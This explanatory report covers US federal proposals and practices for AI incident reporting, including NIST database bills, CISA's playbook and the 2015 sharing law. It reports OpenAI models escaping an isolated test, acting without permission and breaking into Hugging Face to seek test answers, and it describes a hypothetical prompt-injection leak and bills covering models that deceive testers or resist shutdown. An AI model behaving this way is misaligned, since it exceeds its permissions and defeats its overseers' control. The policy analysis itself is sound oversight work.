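# US federal proposals for AI incident reporting and information sharing

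## What would the voluntary NIST reporting bills do?

AI incident reporting means recording when an AI system fails, is attacked or causes harm, and passing the record to someone who can act on it. Aviation and cybersecurity have long had such systems. US federal systems for AI are newer and mostly still proposals, several of which members of Congress and federal agencies have put forward since 2024. The earliest bills rely on voluntary reports and a standards agency that cannot punish anyone, while bills from 2026 would require the largest developers to report, as some states already do.

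The voluntary bills rely on a few terms that are often confused in ordinary speech. In a hypothetical case, a gas company runs a support chatbot that reads documents its customers upload. Someone uploads a gas bill with a hidden instruction to print other customers' records, and the chatbot prints them. The chatbot's tendency to follow instructions in uploaded files was an AI *vulnerability* even before anyone exploited it, because a vulnerability is a weakness in an AI system or its safeguards that someone could exploit or an accident could trigger. The leak is an AI *incident*, an event in which the system caused harm, failed or was compromised. Because it involved an attack, it is also a *security incident*.

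A week later a customer writes that her kitchen smells of gas. The chatbot tells her to relight the pilot and see whether the smell goes away. This is a *safety incident*, even though nobody attacked the system. The underlying problem is the chatbot's tendency to give advice that breaks the company's own rule, which is to leave the house and ring the emergency line. Many security engineers would hesitate to call that tendency a vulnerability. The 2026 House bill's term for it is *flaw*, which covers conditions or behaviours that make a breach of a safety or security policy possible, with or without malice or harm. The hidden-text weakness is therefore a flaw as well.

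### The agencies and the existing catalogue

The government already keeps a catalogue that can hold part of this, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which is a free public record of known weaknesses in software and hardware. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards but does not enforce them, has run it since 2005. Researchers and software vendors submit weaknesses to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the MITRE Corporation maintains and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, sponsors. The NVD copies each new record within about an hour. NIST contractors then add the information a system administrator needs to act, including a severity score and a machine-readable statement of the product versions affected, a process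 NIST calls enrichment. About 300,000 users used the database in the month to 7 April 2026, according to NIST figures in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

The chatbot's hidden-text weakness would fit such a catalogue reasonably well, provided somebody could name the product and its versions. The leak would not fit, because the catalogue lists weaknesses, not events. The gas advice fits worst, because the standard severity score measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. The advice exposed no records, altered no data and left the service running, so it would score close to zero even though it could cause a kitchen explosion. There may also be no faulty version to list, if the same chatbot answers the same question correctly nine times out of ten. Croxton,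 Robusto and colleagues (2024) raised the general problem that the NVD applies only traditional cybersecurity metrics in *Message Incoming*, a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists.

### H.R. 9720, the 2024 bill

Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9720) on 20 September 2024 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The bill has two main parts, one considerably more ambitious than the other.

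The first part concerns the NVD. NIST would set common definitions for AI security vulnerabilities, identify any characteristics that make the NVD unsuitable for managing them, and create separate procedures for those cases. It would also support standards and guidance for handling AI vulnerabilities and start a process to add them to the database "to the greatest extent practicable". The drafters evidently expected that some would not fit. The bills define a vulnerability fairly broadly, as a weakness in an AI system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger. A threat source can be an accidental situation as well as a hostile person. Under this definition, the chatbot's bad gas advice arguably counts as a vulnerability.

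The second part concerns incidents and is much softer. NIST, consulting CISA, would bring together companies, academics, nonprofits, standards bodies, civil society groups and federal agencies "to consider the development of a process" for collecting, reporting and tracking AI incidents voluntarily. This is a discussion about whether to have a reporting system, and nothing in the bill obliges NIST to open one when the discussion ends. The group would

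- define security and safety incidents and work out how to classify them;
- judge whether voluntary tracking is useful and worth its cost;
- identify guidelines and procedures for tracking and reporting across different sectors;
- support standard reporting formats, including automated ones;
- support norms for reporting, including when to make an incident public.

NIST would report the results to Congress within three years of enactment and recommend how organisations might share standardised information. The exercise would cover only "substantial" incidents.

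Reporting would be voluntary, and a separate clause gives NIST no new enforcement authority. Both parts are "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST would have to carry them out only if Congress funded them. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimated that the work would require three employees and cost $3 million over 2025–2029.

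The bill defines "vulnerability" but not "incident" or "substantial". Bill Posey, a Florida Republican who supported the bill, complained about this in committee, according to CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024). The Supreme Court had just overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and Posey argued that elected members should set the scope themselves. He had a point about the drafting, but the omission matters less here because the bill imposes no duty on companies. If it set deadlines and fines, vague terms would leave companies guessing at what the law required.

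The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9720 by voice vote on 25 September 2024, five days after its introduction. Obernolte told colleagues he would fight for a full House vote that year, but none took place. The committee vote is the last action listed in Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Two more ambitious designs from 2024

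In May 2024, Senators Mark Warner (D-VA) and Thom Tillis (R-NC) introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have required NIST to open a public database of AI incidents within one year. Burgan (2024) and Ross both described it as the companion to H.R. 9720. Companion bills usually share a text, but these two share little beyond the NVD update. Under the Senate bill, companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers could report confirmed or suspected incidents through a channel that kept the identities of those affected confidential. NIST would decide which reports showed a material risk and give priority to those involving critical infrastructure, severe or catastrophic impacts, or widely used systems. It could also add incidents from public reports, and would have to anonymise those affected unless they consented to be named.

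The Senate bill also defines a safety incident as an event that increases the risk that an AI system will cause physical or psychological harm, or will endanger life, health, property or the environment. It defines a security incident as an event that makes extracting information about a system, or manipulating it, more likely or easier. The chatbot's gas advice would therefore count even if the customer ignored it and left the house. These definitions cover near-misses, which are a large part of what makes aviation reporting useful, but they also cover much more. Someone who posted a working trick for getting around a chatbot's safeguards would arguably have caused a security incident before anyone tried it. The bill did not become law, and a House version from September 2024 was referred to committees but went no further, according to the tracker Congress Docket (2024).

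The hub that Croxton and colleagues proposed in June 2024, probably to be housed at NIST, would accept reports from the widest range of sources, including companies, researchers, civil society and members of the public. Reports could cover harms that had happened and hazards that could plausibly cause harm. People filing reports could give their names to the hub's staff and stay anonymous to everyone else. Employees would be protected from retaliation, on the model of a California bill then pending. Organisations that let others see a redacted version of their reports would get earlier or fuller access to the pooled data. Croxton and colleagues put the cost at $10–25 million a year. The two main existing collections, run by the OECD and the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, draw mostly on press reports, which Croxton and colleagues thought probably capture a small fraction of what happens.

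### H.R. 9333, the 2026 bill

Ross introduced another bill, H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on 18 June 2026. Beyer joined her again, this time with Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican, instead of Obernolte. A week later the House Science Committee adopted a rewritten version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026).

The new bill's largest change is that NIST, consulting CISA, "shall carry out a program" to support the voluntary reporting, collection and tracking of AI flaws. It must include a national database, which NIST could either create or adapt from an existing one. NIST could run the database itself or hand it to a university, a research institution or a group of them under a cooperative agreement. The program also covers a long list of supporting work, such as severity measures that help people decide which flaws to fix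 first, and faster ways to detect flaws. NIST and the groups it convenes would also consider definitions for nine terms that the field uses loosely, including "failure modes", "hazards", "catastrophes" and "adverse events".

The bill defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. The definition requires neither malicious intent nor resulting harm. It fits the gas advice well, whereas H.R. 9720 covered that advice only on a generous reading. The word "implicit" is a problem, however, because the definition does not settle whether the policy that counts is the model developer's, the gas company's or the public's general sense of how a chatbot ought to behave. On the loosest reading, almost any bad answer reveals a flaw. NIST and its advisers would have to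 decide what counts as a flaw when they write the criteria for entry into the database.

The new bill drops the word "substantial" but otherwise treats incidents almost exactly as the old one did. NIST would convene interested groups to consider a voluntary process for incidents, and would assess whether tracking them is worth the cost. The national database could therefore include the chatbot's tendency to give dangerous advice, but NIST would only study whether to track a case in which it gave that advice to a particular customer. The bill's only deadline is for a report to Congress three years after enactment, so NIST would have no deadline for opening the database.

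The substitute does not promise reporters confidentiality or protect them from liability or retaliation by an employer. It lists industry, academia, nonprofits, standards bodies, civil society groups and public bodies among those who might share information, but not individual users. The woman with the gas leak could still report, since the text does not limit who may submit, but no clause specifically addresses reports from people like her. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, the sponsors' own account from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, describes the programme more narrowly than the text does, as a way for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models.

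According to the House Science Committee, it voted 29–0 on 25 June 2026 to send H.R. 9333 to the full House. Other bills in the same session, including the Workforce for AI Trust Act, were approved 35–0. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. H.R. 9333 will also lapse if it is not law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

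### NIST's money and the backlog

One practical objection is that NIST cannot keep up with the catalogue it already has, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The database's problems have worsened since 2024, when Ross acknowledged its "significant funding and scaling challenges" and said she and her colleagues were looking for the money.

Enrichment nearly stopped when NIST's contract for the work lapsed in February 2024. CISA had provided nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, about half the NVD's funding, but did not renew it for 2024. NIST announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General later calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 entries a month, but NIST had never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 entries in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

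On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry and began enriching only those that meet its priority criteria. The rest stay in the catalogue with the label "lowest priority", and the older backlog moved to "not scheduled". Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, a record, but still fell behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, who told a conference on 15 April that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

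One reply is that money was only part of the problem. The inspector general found that NIST had no strategic plan for the database, that the responsible division chief had been unwilling to ask for more funds, and that NIST and CISA had duplicated each other's enrichment work at least 21,000 times. NIST accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, though its lawyers called the draft report unfair and said it ignored NIST's legal duties. If poor management caused much of the backlog, better management can reduce it, but past mismanagement is a weak argument for giving the same managers a second, harder database.

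Judging the severity of AI flaws would be harder than judging that of ordinary software flaws, which is already difficult. When the inspector general's own specialists scored 69 vulnerabilities twice each, the two scores matched for only 8. NIST reasonably responded that its analysts train for months and double-check every score. But those analysts use a mature scoring standard, whereas for AI flaws, H.R. 9333 would have NIST help develop the methods first.

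H.R. 9333 offers a better answer, because a separate database at a university would keep AI flaws out of the NVD's queue. The university would need funding, but the bill doesn't specify an amount. The $3 million estimate for H.R. 9720 covered a study and an update to an existing catalogue, and is far less than the $10–25 million a year that Croxton and colleagues thought a working hub would need. The committee also showed little interest in spending. At the same session, it advanced a bill by Obernolte to write NIST's AI centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). He offered amendments to raise the centre's authorised funding to $100 million and to let it hire enough technical experts, but withdrew both.

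### Would anyone report?

The NVD receives too many reports, and researchers and vendors submit most of them without being legally required to. That is encouraging for voluntary AI reporting, but software vulnerabilities are easier to report than AI incidents. The person who finds a vulnerability gets credit, the vendor often has a fix ready, and customers expect to be told. An AI company whose model gave someone dangerous advice has no patch to announce and may fear a lawsuit.

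Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, wrote that many people who find flaws in general-purpose AI systems do not report them, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They blamed a lack of legal protection for independent testing and the absence of any system for distributing findings. H.R. 9333 would create a national database for distributing findings but would not add legal protection, so researchers who fear legal action from a developer would have the same reason not to report flaws.

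Supporters of voluntary reporting usually point to aviation. Sen. Mark Warner's office, in *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), credited incident reporting with deepening aviation's safety culture. Croxton and colleagues, who also took aviation as a model, argued that companies would report to NIST to build public trust, to earn favour with enforcement agencies, and because NIST does not regulate them. But the aviation system they used as a model is confidential, and NASA runs it for the aviation regulator so that a neutral party receives the reports. Their hub and the Secure AI Act both copied the confidentiality. H.R. 9333 leaves it out, which removes much of the reason to expect companies to report anything embarrassing.

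NIST could fix some of this without new legislation, since the bill tells it to consider how reported flaws should be shared and to support norms for disclosure. A university running the database could promise discretion in its terms of use. Neither NIST nor the university could give a company immunity from lawsuits. As the bill is written, the database would probably hold mostly flaws that outside researchers feel safe disclosing and developers have already fixed. It would hold far fewer of the failures that only the developer knows about, which the mandatory bills of 2026 target. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026), Satya Thallam, who co-wrote the hub proposal, traced recent testing failures at leading AI companies to faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented, and suggested that Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting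 regime in response.

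## How does CISA's playbook ask companies to share information, and does it still work?

H.R. 9333 would create a national database without guaranteeing its contributors confidentiality. CISA has offered a confidential route for some AI reports since 14 January 2025, when it published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is CISA's partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook is only guidance, so it imposes no duty, sets no deadline and creates no legal protection of its own. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) says the playbook is for AI providers, developers and adopters. The firm that trained the gas company's chatbot model is a developer and the gas company is an adopter, so either could report.

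CISA developed the playbook through two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which participants talked through an invented emergency. Microsoft hosted the first in Reston, Virginia, in June, with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second in San Francisco, using a scenario set in financial services. One aim was to capture information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents", according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

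The finished playbook is more conventional than that. It defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that depend on it, or of the information they hold. Federal law has long defined ordinary computer incidents in much the same way. The playbook doesn't cover fairness or ethics, and its definition also excludes most safety failures that involve no attack, such as the chatbot's gas advice.

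The intruder need not be human, though. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although no outsider attacked, the models entered systems without permission, which seems to fit the definition. The playbook would probably not cover a model that deceived its testers but stayed inside its test environment, even if the testers found it alarming.

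### Following one report

If the gas company belonged to JCDC and discovered the hidden-text leak, it would send JCDC an incident report. (A company outside the partnership can use CISA's public reporting form.) The report would explain what happened and when, how the company found out, which AI system and data the attack affected, and what the company has done to contain it. The most useful technical details for other companies are the hidden text itself, the account that uploaded the file, and any network addresses the attacker used.

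The underlying weakness goes in a separate vulnerability report, which gives the model's name and version, the steps that reproduce the problem, and any known fix. CISA handles these reports through coordinated disclosure, in which it contacts the supplier privately, allows time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. CISA's general disclosure policy says it may publish after 45 days if the supplier does not respond. That timetable suits ordinary software, where a fix is usually a new version. But a developer may be able to make a language model less likely to follow hidden instructions without fully preventing it, and it is then unclear when the problem counts as fixed.

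The company also decides how far its report may travel. It does this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams around the world use:

- TLP:RED restricts the information to the individual people who receive it.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets recipients share it inside their own organisation with those who need it.
- TLP:AMBER also lets them share it with clients who need it to protect themselves.
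- TLP:GREEN lets them share it within their professional community, but not publicly.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

Anyone who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must ask the sender. The labels are a convention, and the main penalty for ignoring one is lost trust. Senders also have to weigh confidentiality against how widely a warning can spread. If the gas company chose RED, CISA's analyst would need its permission before warning a bank whose chatbot runs on the same model.

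CISA then checks the report, compares it with others and decides whom to warn. It can pass the technical details to other partners without identifying the company, bring the affected companies together, or publish an advisory. Partners get information such as signs of the attack to look for in their own records and steps that reduce the risk. This could help when a researcher tells only one developer about a flaw that several share, a problem Longpre and Appel described. But the playbook lists what CISA *may* do with a report and does not commit CISA to sending anything back to the company.

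### What the 2015 sharing law protects

The playbook relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect companies from lawsuits over sharing information, because a TLP label gives no such protection. Lawyers call the law "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency, which was created three years later. The law covers *cyber threat indicators*, meaning information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a vulnerability, a method of exploiting it or the harm an attack caused, and *defensive measures*, meaning techniques that detect or block an attack. The gas company's report on the hidden text should qualify. Before sending it, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, which would normally include the leaked customer records.

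If the company follows the law's procedures, nobody can sue it for sharing the information. For a report to the government, those procedures generally mean going through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent. The report is exempt from public-records requests, and sending it does not waive legal privilege. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists both protections alongside the limits on liability. Government bodies may use the report for cybersecurity, to prevent death or serious economic harm, and to investigate certain crimes, but not to regulate the company's lawful activities. The law has DHS pass indicators on to several other federal bodies, including the Defense and Justice Departments.

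The protection covers only the act of sharing, so customers whose records the chatbot printed could still sue the gas company over the leak.

The law doesn't cover many AI failures. It defines a threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of that system or its data. The gas advice involved no such effort. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, are a harder case. If someone uses one to get nerve agent instructions from a chatbot, the servers are unharmed and no data leaks. The law also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, and many jailbreaks do only that. A developer's lawyer could not be confident that the law protects a report about a jailbreak, though other developers might well want that report most.

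### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress set the 2015 sharing law to expire after ten years. CISA published the playbook less than nine months before the expiration date, and since then the legal protection has depended on spending bills.

| Date | What happened | Protection then ran until |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original term ended | No protection |
| 12 November 2025 | The bill that ended a government shutdown revived the law | 30 January 2026 |
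| 30 January 2026 | The first extension ran out | No protection |
| 3 February 2026 | The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026 revived the law again | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | A stopgap funding law extended it before it could lapse | 11 December 2026 |

The first lapse lasted six weeks and the second four days. The February act applied retroactively to 30 September 2025, according to the legal analysis *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. This helps companies that kept sharing during the lapses but not those that stopped, and a lawyer advising a client in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would backdate the protection. Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials, executives and security experts worried during the first lapse that the government was receiving less information, though nobody seems to have measured how much less.

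The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which has no expiry date, gave companies a partial substitute. It keeps qualifying reports to the government out of public-records requests and civil suits, but it does not protect companies that warn each other directly, which is much of what the 2015 law is for.

Short extensions cause some of the same problems as lapses. They make it hard for companies to plan around the law or know whether they can rely on it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) pointed out. Setting up a contract or an automated system to exchange threat data takes longer than the ten weeks the latest extension added.

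A long renewal of the information sharing law has wide support but is stuck in the Senate. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the law for ten years, and the Senate version would not. Thirty-five business groups asked the negotiators to adopt the House language, arguing that AI has "collapsed" the time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack on it, so defenders need to share information faster. Trump administration cyber officials also want a straightforward extension. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only if it comes with limits on CISA, whose past work on disinformation he regards as a threat to free speech. The Biden administration denied that the work infringed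 on free speech. This dispute over CISA's conduct has held up the renewal for over a year, though it has little to do with whether companies should share threat data.

Another short extension looks more likely than a long one. Government funding also runs out on 11 December, and senators expect a stopgap lasting until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The last two stopgaps also extended the sharing law, though Congress doesn't have to include it in the next one. The February renewal changed only the expiry date, and even a ten-year extension would not change how the law treats jailbreaks and bad advice unless Congress also changed the definitions.

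### Who receives the reports now

CISA has shrunk from well over 3,000 employees at the start of 2025 to 2,540 in DHS's plan for the October 2025 shutdown, which said 889 of them would keep working. The shutdown began the day after the sharing law first expired. For six weeks, companies reporting AI incidents had no statutory protection, and CISA had only about a third of its remaining staff to receive the reports. Davis Wright Tremaine warned at the time that the law's lapse could severely limit CISA's information sharing, though it didn't affect the agency's core powers.

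In 2025 DHS also abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, under which companies and officials had discussed threats in private. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, omits the liability protections that companies valued most in the old council, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. JCDC is separate from ANCHOR-CI, but many of the same companies deal with both, and those that become cautious in one are unlikely to be frank in the other.

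The administration's own July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a new body to handle AI reports, an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). ISACs are organisations, usually run by an industry for itself, whose members warn each other about threats. DHS was to set up the AI version with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber office. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Nick Andersen, who led CISA's cybersecurity division, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he also said the government wanted to "get that relationship right".

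IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, had already questioned the need for a separate AI centre. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* welcomed the attention to threat sharing but argued for using existing centres. The argument has some force, because gas utilities already have an ISAC and a gas company has little reason to pay attention to a second one. But the same model may run chatbots at a utility, a bank and a hospital. Each sector's centre would then see one odd incident, while an AI centre might see a pattern across all three.

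The White House has been building its own channels for sharing information. In July 2026 it announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). In October President Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) described CISA as "nowhere to be seen" in it. The task force has set up a subcommittee on incident reporting and response. On 12 November its members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, EconoTimes reported, citing Reuters. The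 task force cannot grant that protection itself, but the 2015 sharing law already provides much of it, as long as Congress keeps the law in force.

None of this has formally replaced the playbook. CISA intended to update it periodically, but no revised edition seems to have appeared. CISA also has not published a count of the reports it has received under the playbook, so outsiders cannot tell whether there have been hundreds or none. A yearly total would identify nobody, so confidentiality does not explain its absence. The think tank CNAS (2026) observed that the administration's approach to AI-enabled attacks relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the sharing law makes possible, and gave the example of an attack that Anthropic found by monitoring its own systems. In such cases, the government depends on the developer to report the attack voluntarily.

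## What would the mandatory bills require, and of whom?

Neither NIST nor CISA can make an AI developer report an incident. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which mainly runs export controls, came closer in September 2024, when it proposed a reporting rule for advanced AI. The rule would have applied to companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to owners of the largest computing clusters. Every quarter, these companies would have told the Bureau what they were training and what they planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have asked how they protected their models' *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model and would let a thief run it. It would also have asked for the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

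The proposed Commerce rule would have required regular reports on AI development but set no special deadline for incidents, so a theft of model weights in January might not have been reported until April. The rule also depended on President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalised the rule. Two House bills from 2026 would put a reporting duty into statute, which a new president could not revoke by order.

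### Two House bills

In June 2026, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, which deals only with reporting. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the broader *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. FRONTIER would also require published safety plans and outside audits, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It grew out of a June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

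Neither bill has become law. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on FRONTIER after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Like H.R. 9333, both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

| | Moran's bill | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models that Commerce designates, using capability or other thresholds | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
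| Normal deadline | 7 days, to Commerce | 72 hours, to Commerce |
| Urgent cases | Sooner, on a timetable Commerce sets | 24 hours, to law enforcement, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Who else learns of it | Ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or under way | State attorneys general who opt in; Congress and the president get anonymised annual totals |
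| Use against the developer | Barred, with exceptions | Not barred |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |
| Reports from the public | No channel | Confidential channel |

FRONTIER makes its 24-hour reporting deadline an exception to its 72-hour one, so on a literal reading the most urgent reports might go to the police and never reach Commerce. The sponsors presumably meant developers to notify both.

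The maximum fines are modest for the biggest companies. FRONTIER defines its top tier of developers partly by AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, or about $9 million a day. A daily fine of $1 million would add roughly a tenth to that. The same fine would hurt a small developer much more, and FRONTIER's duty to report incidents applies regardless of revenue.

### What counts as an incident?

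FRONTIER requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone gets into a frontier model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

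A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Stolen weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt.

The June draft gave developers 15 days to report rather than three, but its list of incidents included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", however minor. That would include every successful jailbreak, and people jailbreak chatbots all the time. FRONTIER dropped that item and added the ones on catastrophic harm and deception. A three-day deadline is much easier to defend for this shorter list than for the draft's.

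Moran's bill covers what a model can do as well as what has happened. Developers would report stolen weights, credible attempts to steal them, and behaviour suggesting that a model was trying to evade oversight, deceive its testers or resist being shut down. They would also report certain abilities, even if nobody had misused them: speeding up serious cyberattacks, helping people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and accelerating AI research unprompted in ways that could threaten national security or public safety.

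This requirement could produce a report on nearly every new flagship model, since Commerce would choose which models to cover partly for their dangerous capabilities. Early notice of such capabilities is useful, but this part of the bill resembles the 2024 census more than incident reporting.

Moran's bill also covers near misses, but only when luck prevented the harm. If a model gave someone workable instructions for a biological weapon, but the person lacked the laboratory skills to follow them, the developer would have to report it. If the developer's own filter had blocked the answer, the near-miss clause would not apply, even if every earlier safeguard had failed. This limit excludes millions of routine refusals, but it also excludes cases where only the last safeguard worked.

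Neither bill would require a report about the gas company's leaked records or its chatbot's advice about the pilot light. Reporting either incident would remain voluntary.

### What could the government do with a report?

A developer is more likely to write a full report if nobody can use it in court. Moran's bill would exempt reports from public-records laws, keep them out of lawsuits against the developer that filed them, and bar federal, state and local governments from using them to regulate that developer. Agencies could still act on a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and Commerce could use it to enforce the reporting duty. Victims could sue using evidence from other sources.

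Preventing a risk often means regulating somebody. If an agency relied on a report to order a model off the market and described the order as prevention, the developer would call it regulation, and the bill does not specify which it would be.

FRONTIER gives developers much less protection. Commerce would have to limit access to staff who need the information, but prosecutors could use a report against the company that filed it. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the reports and could sue over breaches of the bill's reporting rules. The bill exempts outside assessors' reports from public-records law but not incident reports, although the general trade-secret exemption would cover parts of those.

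A careful lawyer would therefore keep a FRONTIER report short, which the bill would allow. The report would have to give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and state whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Commerce could require more by regulation. Moran's bill would require from the start any known causes, suspected attackers and failed safeguards, with follow-up reports as the developer learns more.

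### Would the bills have caught the Hugging Face breach?

The July 2026 breach happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had deliberately reduced their safeguards and put them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's first account (2026), the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026).

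Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. US state laws did not require OpenAI to announce this, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office, and the breach was reportable under the EU's AI Act, according to Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

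Moran's bill would very probably have required a report if Commerce had designated the models. That condition might not have been met, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Commerce could hardly designate such a model by name, so its thresholds would have to cover unreleased models automatically.

OpenAI's best argument against reporting would have been the bill's exception for tests. The exception applies to behaviour that arises *solely* because a test was designed to elicit it, in a model that is not in production use, and only if the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act once deployed. OpenAI's test did prompt the models to hack, but it was designed to measure hacking inside a sealed environment, not to make the models escape and attack another company. That alone should rule out the exception. Even if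 the exception applied, the bill has a separate category for dangerous hacking abilities, which has no exception for tests.

Under FRONTIER, the case depends on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. The breach fell far short of the 50-casualty threshold, and the deception category has an exception for tests that the loss-of-control category lacks. OpenAI could argue that it never lost control because it stopped the tests once it noticed the problem. That argument seems weak, because the models had spent days attacking another company without OpenAI's knowledge. Observers told Booth that this was the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. Still, a developer facing fines would want a definition, and the bill does not include one in its list of regulations for Commerce to write.

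FRONTIER would also apply only if at least one of the models involved had passed 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI described the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that was also involved, but this does not establish whether either model passed that threshold.

The deadlines are harder to apply because OpenAI learned about the problem in stages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives four dates on which the reporting period might have begun.

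| What OpenAI knew | FRONTIER report due | Moran report due |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team saw models reach the internet and exchange messages without permission | Late May or early June | Early June |
| 5 July: staff opened a security incident after the models' activity knocked out an internal service | 8 July | 12 July |
| 19 July: an alert led investigators to the models' activity | 22 July | 26 July |
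| 20 July: investigators linked it to Hugging Face | 23 July | 27 July |

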